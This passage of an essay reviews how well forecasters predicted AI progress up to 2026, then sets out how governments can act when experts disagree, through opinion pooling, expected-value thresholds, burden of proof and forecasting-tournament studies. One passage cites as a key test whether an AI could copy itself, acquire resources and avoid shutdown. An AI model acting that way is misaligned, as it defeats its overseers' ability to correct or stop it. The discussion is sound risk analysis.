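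After METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, the forecasters behind the scenario moved their dates earlier. According to thezvi, they calculated that if METR was right, AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of the scenario. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance. Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that can take over AI research moved from around 2030 to 2027. Even people known for expecting rapid progress had not expected this much. Nobody can yet score the scenario's most important claims, which are about what happens after AI takes over the research.

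### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

The largest forecasting failure was in mathematics. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in late 2024, the best models solved 2% of its problems, which usually take specialists hours or days. Three Fields medalists, Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds, agreed that the problems were exceptionally difficult. Tao thought that in the near term, solving them without a specialist would take someone like a graduate student in a related field, working with AI and algebra software.

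The mathematicians were right about the difficulty, but within weeks o3 scored about 24% without a graduate student's help. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which was a reason to discount that result. But in 2026, AI began solving problems that nobody had solved before, and access to solutions cannot explain that.

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important in mathematics. People had solved only one of the seven. The researchers' median date was about 2054. In 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%.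 Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects who deserves credit but has little bearing on the forecast, which was wrong by 28 years.

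More results followed within weeks. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Computer scientists had used it to argue that many other problems are hard. On 20 November, as Tao described on his blog, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that fluid speeds can become infinite even without an outside force. AI did much of the work, and a computer can check the proof. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, also appeared in November.

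A median forecast of 2054 still allows some chance of success by 2026. If the median researcher expected the same chance every year, a 50% chance over about 30 years works out to about 2.3% a year, or roughly 4% over the 21 months that it actually took. The real answers probably implied less, since most people expect a difficult achievement to become more likely as the technology improves. A single miss of this size could be chance, but progress had already come sooner than researchers and superforecasters expected several times.

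Todd attributes his mistake to an assumption that others probably shared, that there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. This was a reasonable view of how AI works, but it was wrong about mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress, in July 2025. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy" that year, a year for which he judged 16 of his own 17 predictions correct.

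### How much the scores prove

Most of these results happened because AI improved faster than people expected, so they amount to far fewer independent tests than they seem to. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave each of the four AI outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI. But once language models improved quickly, high scores on all four became likely together. If the four outcomes count as a single test, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of two to four.

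Todd's comparison has the same problem, and it covers only 18 months. Someone who always expects rapid progress would have done badly from 1957 to 1967 and very well from 2024 to 2026 without learning anything in between. Finding out who can predict AI would also require scores from a period when progress slowed, to see who noticed the change in time.

Benchmark results also do not settle the argument about when strong AI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest but were no more accurate. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect scores to rise rapidly and still think strong AI is decades away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree partly about this, and a correct forecast for FrontierMath would not show which of them is right.

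Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. In an analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament, Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. The main exception is the AI companies' revenue, which shows that customers will pay for these systems, though an economy can spend $100 billion a year on a product without changing much.

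The most important forecasts cannot be checked yet. In the 2022 tournament, people who forecast the near future more accurately did not tend toward any particular view of the long-term risks, so their accuracy is no guide to whose long-term view to trust. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060 and the median expert in 2046. The question defined advanced AI as a single system that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners.

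Another forecast has an earlier deadline, 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the domain experts, only five of whom answered, gave 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83, both very poor. If he does not, they will score 0.0001 and 0.0081, and the superforecasters will have won by less than a hundredth of a point.

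## What to do when experts disagree about a consequential technology

Governments often have to act before experts agree. Suppose a labour ministry must decide this year whether to set up a retraining scheme that people will need only if strong AI arrives within ten years. One group of experts puts the chance at 2% and another at 40%. The officials cannot tell which group is right, and by the time they can, it may be too late to train anyone.

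### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, in which two equally able people look at the same evidence and reach different answers. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), describe an example from David Christensen. Five friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally. One calculates that each owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks both should now treat the two answers as equally likely, a position Adam Elga calls the equal weight view. Neither can dismiss the other's answer just because it differs from their own, since that would assume their own is correct.

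Thomas Kelly argued instead that whoever reasoned correctly from the evidence should stand firm. In his view, the two friends' opinions cancel out, leaving only the bill as evidence, and the bill supports only one answer. Kelly later accepted that another person's opinion can be a good reason to lose confidence, though how much varies from case to case. In an extreme case from Jennifer Lackey, a colleague insists that 2 + 2 is not 4, and the sensible conclusion is that something is wrong with the colleague.

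Giving each opinion equal weight works in the restaurant case because the friends know from earlier bills how reliable each other's arithmetic is. Experts on strong AI have no similar way to compare their reliability, and each group can point to something the others lack. Kelly's advice is no easier to follow, since each group believes it has read the evidence correctly, and an official who cannot assess the evidence has no reading of their own to defend.

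Two people can both reason perfectly and still disagree about AI if they begin with different views of how fast the world usually changes. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann shows that perfectly rational people must have identical estimates if they start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting points is doubtful in practice.

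### Pooling 2% and 40%

The ministry could simply combine the two numbers. The plain average is 21%. Another method, the geometric mean of the odds, first turns each probability into odds by dividing it by the chance that the event will not happen. A 2% chance becomes 2/98, or 1/49, and a 40% chance becomes 40/60, or 2/3. The pooled odds are the square root of their product:

√(1/49 × 2/3) ≈ 0.117

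Turning this back into a probability gives 0.117/1.117, or about 10%.

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain average when one expert is right and nobody can tell which. If the true chance is equally likely to be 2% or 40%, the overall chance is 21%. The plain average also keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose that exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The plain average gives every event one chance in three. The geometric mean of the odds gives each about 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. Rescaling corrects the total, but then the probability of an event depends on which other events someone asked about.

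People who prefer the geometric mean usually assume that each expert has already weighed all the evidence, so that an extreme answer reflects strong evidence. They also like how it handles new evidence. Suppose an AI passes a test that it would pass with 90% probability if strong AI were coming within ten years, and 30% otherwise. The result triples the odds, so the 2% group should move to 5.8% and the 40% group to 66.7%.

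| | Update each group, then pool | Pool first, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 36.2% | 44.4% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 25.9% | 25.9% |

With the plain average, the answer depends on whether the ministry averages or updates first, which seems arbitrary. Elkin and Pettigrew reply that the weights should change when the test result arrives, because one group expected it more. The 40% group gave the result a 54% chance and the 2% group gave it 31%. If the ministry adjusts their weights in that proportion, to about 63% and 37%, updating first also gives 44.4%.

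The geometric mean also gives more weight to extreme answers, which is an advantage if the sceptical group has strong evidence and a serious fault if the group is just overconfident. One reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* replied that the geometric mean consistently beats the plain average on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. That is a good reason to use it for ordinary questions with many forecasters, but a weaker one when forecasters are split into two groups and no similar event has ever happened.

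Neither method works if the experts have independent evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Each discovery divides the odds by three, so together they divide the odds by nine, and the right answer is 10%. Any average of the two estimates would still be 25%. The ministry should therefore ask the experts what they have seen as well as what they conclude.

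### Weighting by track record

The ministry could also give more weight to the group with the better record. A natural rule is to multiply each group's weight by the probability it gave to what actually happened. The table shows the effect on the pooled estimate:

| Weight on the 40% group | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.5% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 21% | 10.4% |
| 75% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
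| 98.5% | 39.4% | 38.7% |

Choosing the weights is harder than calculating the average. Suppose the 40% group had the same record as the domain experts in the 2022 tournament, and the other group had the same record as the superforecasters. The experts and superforecasters tied across all 38 questions, which suggests equal weights. On the four AI outcomes, the experts did better by a factor of about three if the outcomes count as one test, or about 65 if they count as four. That would give the 40% group 75% or 98.5% of the weight. The weighted average can therefore be anything from 21% to 39%, depending on which questions the officials consider relevant and how closely related they think the answers are.

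These records also cover less than three years. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use questions that resolve in 2030 to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks.

### When a low probability is enough

The ministry may not need an exact probability. A simple rule is to act if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the event, *L* is the loss that acting would avoid and *C* is the cost of acting. Only avoidable losses count. If strong AI would cost workers $100 billion and retraining would prevent a fifth of that, *L* is $20 billion. If the scheme costs $1 billion, it is worth paying for when *p* is above 1/20, or 5%.

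The table shows what a ministry should do about a $1 billion scheme at each of the four estimates:

| Avoidable loss | Threshold | 2% | 10% | 21% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1% | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| $20 billion | 5% | Don't act | Act | Act | Act |
| $6 billion | 17% | Don't act | Don't act | Act | Act |
| $2 billion | 50% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |

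The choice of pooling method matters only in the third row. In the top and bottom rows, the experts' disagreement makes no difference to the decision. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes a sceptic who made a similar point about catastrophe. The sceptic thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

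The rule leaves out the option of waiting. If a cheap study would show within a year which group was right, and the scheme would work almost as well a year later, the ministry should pay for the study first.

### Invented probabilities and the cost of precaution

The rule can justify almost anything if the stakes are large enough. If a government values each life at $10 million, the extinction of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. Someone who claims a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction can justify spending up to $80 million to prevent it, and more if future generations count. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. The mugger can offer a reward large enough to make up for however little the man believes the promise.

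Nobody can reliably distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-million chance. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked 11 sceptics for the chance of an AI catastrophe, the lowest answer was one in a billion at the start of the study and one in a million two months later. (One sceptic's forecast rose only because of a typing error in the original.) Anyone can also invent an equally small chance that a precaution will cause a disaster. These are good reasons to ignore tiny probabilities with no evidence behind them, but they don't apply to a chance of 2% or 10%, which is higher than the yearly chance of the house fires most people insure against.

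A larger number may also have little evidence behind it, a complaint Narayanan and Kapoor made about forecasts of extinction. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests that officials also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn's example is a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. Judging by the visible sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But the die could have anywhere from one to four stars, so the chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6.

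A forecast of 25% could come from someone who has strong evidence on both sides, or from someone who has almost none. Research is more valuable in the second case, because that person may change their mind as soon as some evidence appears. Knowing which case applies doesn't settle what the ministry should do in the meantime. If the evidence shows only that the chance is somewhere between 0.1% and 99%, officials can't tell whether it exceeds a threshold of 5%, and they still have to use their judgment.

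Precautions also do harm that their budgets don't include. Delaying AI would delay any medicines it helped to discover, and a country that stopped alone might leave the technology to a less careful one. *C* should include that harm, so each measure has its own threshold. A $10 million testing laboratory that would prevent $1 billion of losses is justified by a 1% chance. A ban that would cost $1 trillion and prevent $5 trillion of losses needs a 20% chance. A ministry that puts the chance at 10% should build the laboratory and reject the ban.

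### Who bears the burden of proof

Who has the burden of proof in the argument about strong AI depends on the claim, though people on each side assign it to the other. The burden is on anyone who says that strong AI is impossible, because they have to rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of yet, while those who say it is possible in principle can point to the brain. But a person who says that strong AI will arrive by 2035 needs much more than the brain to support that date.

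In the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader placed the burden of proof on people who fear an AI catastrophe, because nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that could kill everyone. The reader thought this explained why worried people rely on long theoretical arguments, while sceptics can point to history. Another replied that this does not make the long arguments any better. In this second reader's view, most such arguments about the future turn out to be wrong, and one that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably too weak.

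Both sceptics and people who fear AI can cite historical precedents, and they disagree partly over which one applies. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Those who feared AI started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals disappeared. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that in 2022 superforecasters and experts gave similar answers where there was clear past data, such as on global warming, and disagreed about events that had never happened.

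The burden of proof also determines what people do while the evidence is incomplete, so it should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Criminal courts require near-certainty because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely than not. Likewise, a ministry that would act on a 5% chance of strong AI doesn't need proof that strong AI is likely. Anyone who wants it to do nothing must argue that the chance is below 5% or that the scheme would not work. In 1939 Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and keep their results secret.

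### The adversarial collaboration

Governments would find their task easier if the experts could settle their differences. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament barely changed either side's views of AI risk, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the two sides had not understood each other.

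The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study. For eight weeks they debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. They forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an "existential catastrophe", meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives the median answers:

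| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
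| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two sides agreed almost completely that something very close to strong AI would arrive this century, but disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics expected centuries more to pass before AI became more powerful than humanity, and thought that killing everyone would remain difficult.

The debate contributed little even to the small convergence in forecasts of catastrophe. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release. The remaining disagreement does not seem to come from misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly and could defend their views, so other experts might be easier to persuade.

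Researchers in other fields also report mixed results from working with opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

The groups and the organisers also came up with about 250 "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and could change people's minds about the risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if this happened, because they distrusted theory but would respond to a demonstration, and the concerned group would worry less if it did not. For a typical pair of opponents, who started 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would narrow the gap to an expected 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5%. A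 government that waits for the experts to agree should therefore not expect an answer by 2030.

### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a related study, looked for better questions. In it, 21 experts and three superforecasters each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In interviews of about an hour, they then named earlier events that would change that probability and estimated by how much. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram of events that would each make the final outcome more or less likely.

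The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters to rate them. A useful question must have a real chance of changing someone's mind, so an event that would multiply a person's estimate by ten is a poor indicator if that person is sure it will never happen. The researchers expressed each question's value as the percentage of uncertainty about extinction that its answer was expected to remove.

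They compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (*p* = 0.025). Some results:

| Question | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths by 2050, with an ineffective response? | 6.34% |
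| Will AI systems deprive many people in a country of money, votes or free movement by 2030? | 3.55% |
| Will a computer pass the Turing test in a well-known bet? (popular question) | 0.27% |
| Will machines match human intelligence? (popular question) | 0.14% |

The study was small, and the superforecasters spent no more than a minute on each forecast, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between the types of question is more informative. Superforecasters would learn much more about the risk from AI causing actual harm than from the arrival of human-level AI, which most sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected this century. The experts, most of whom were worried about extinction, also valued questions about whether developers could make advanced AI reliably do what people intend.

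McCaslin and colleagues suggest using such questions to help governments decide which warning signs to watch. But the sign that would most persuade superforecasters is a large number of deaths, and a government that waited for it would act too late to prevent those deaths.
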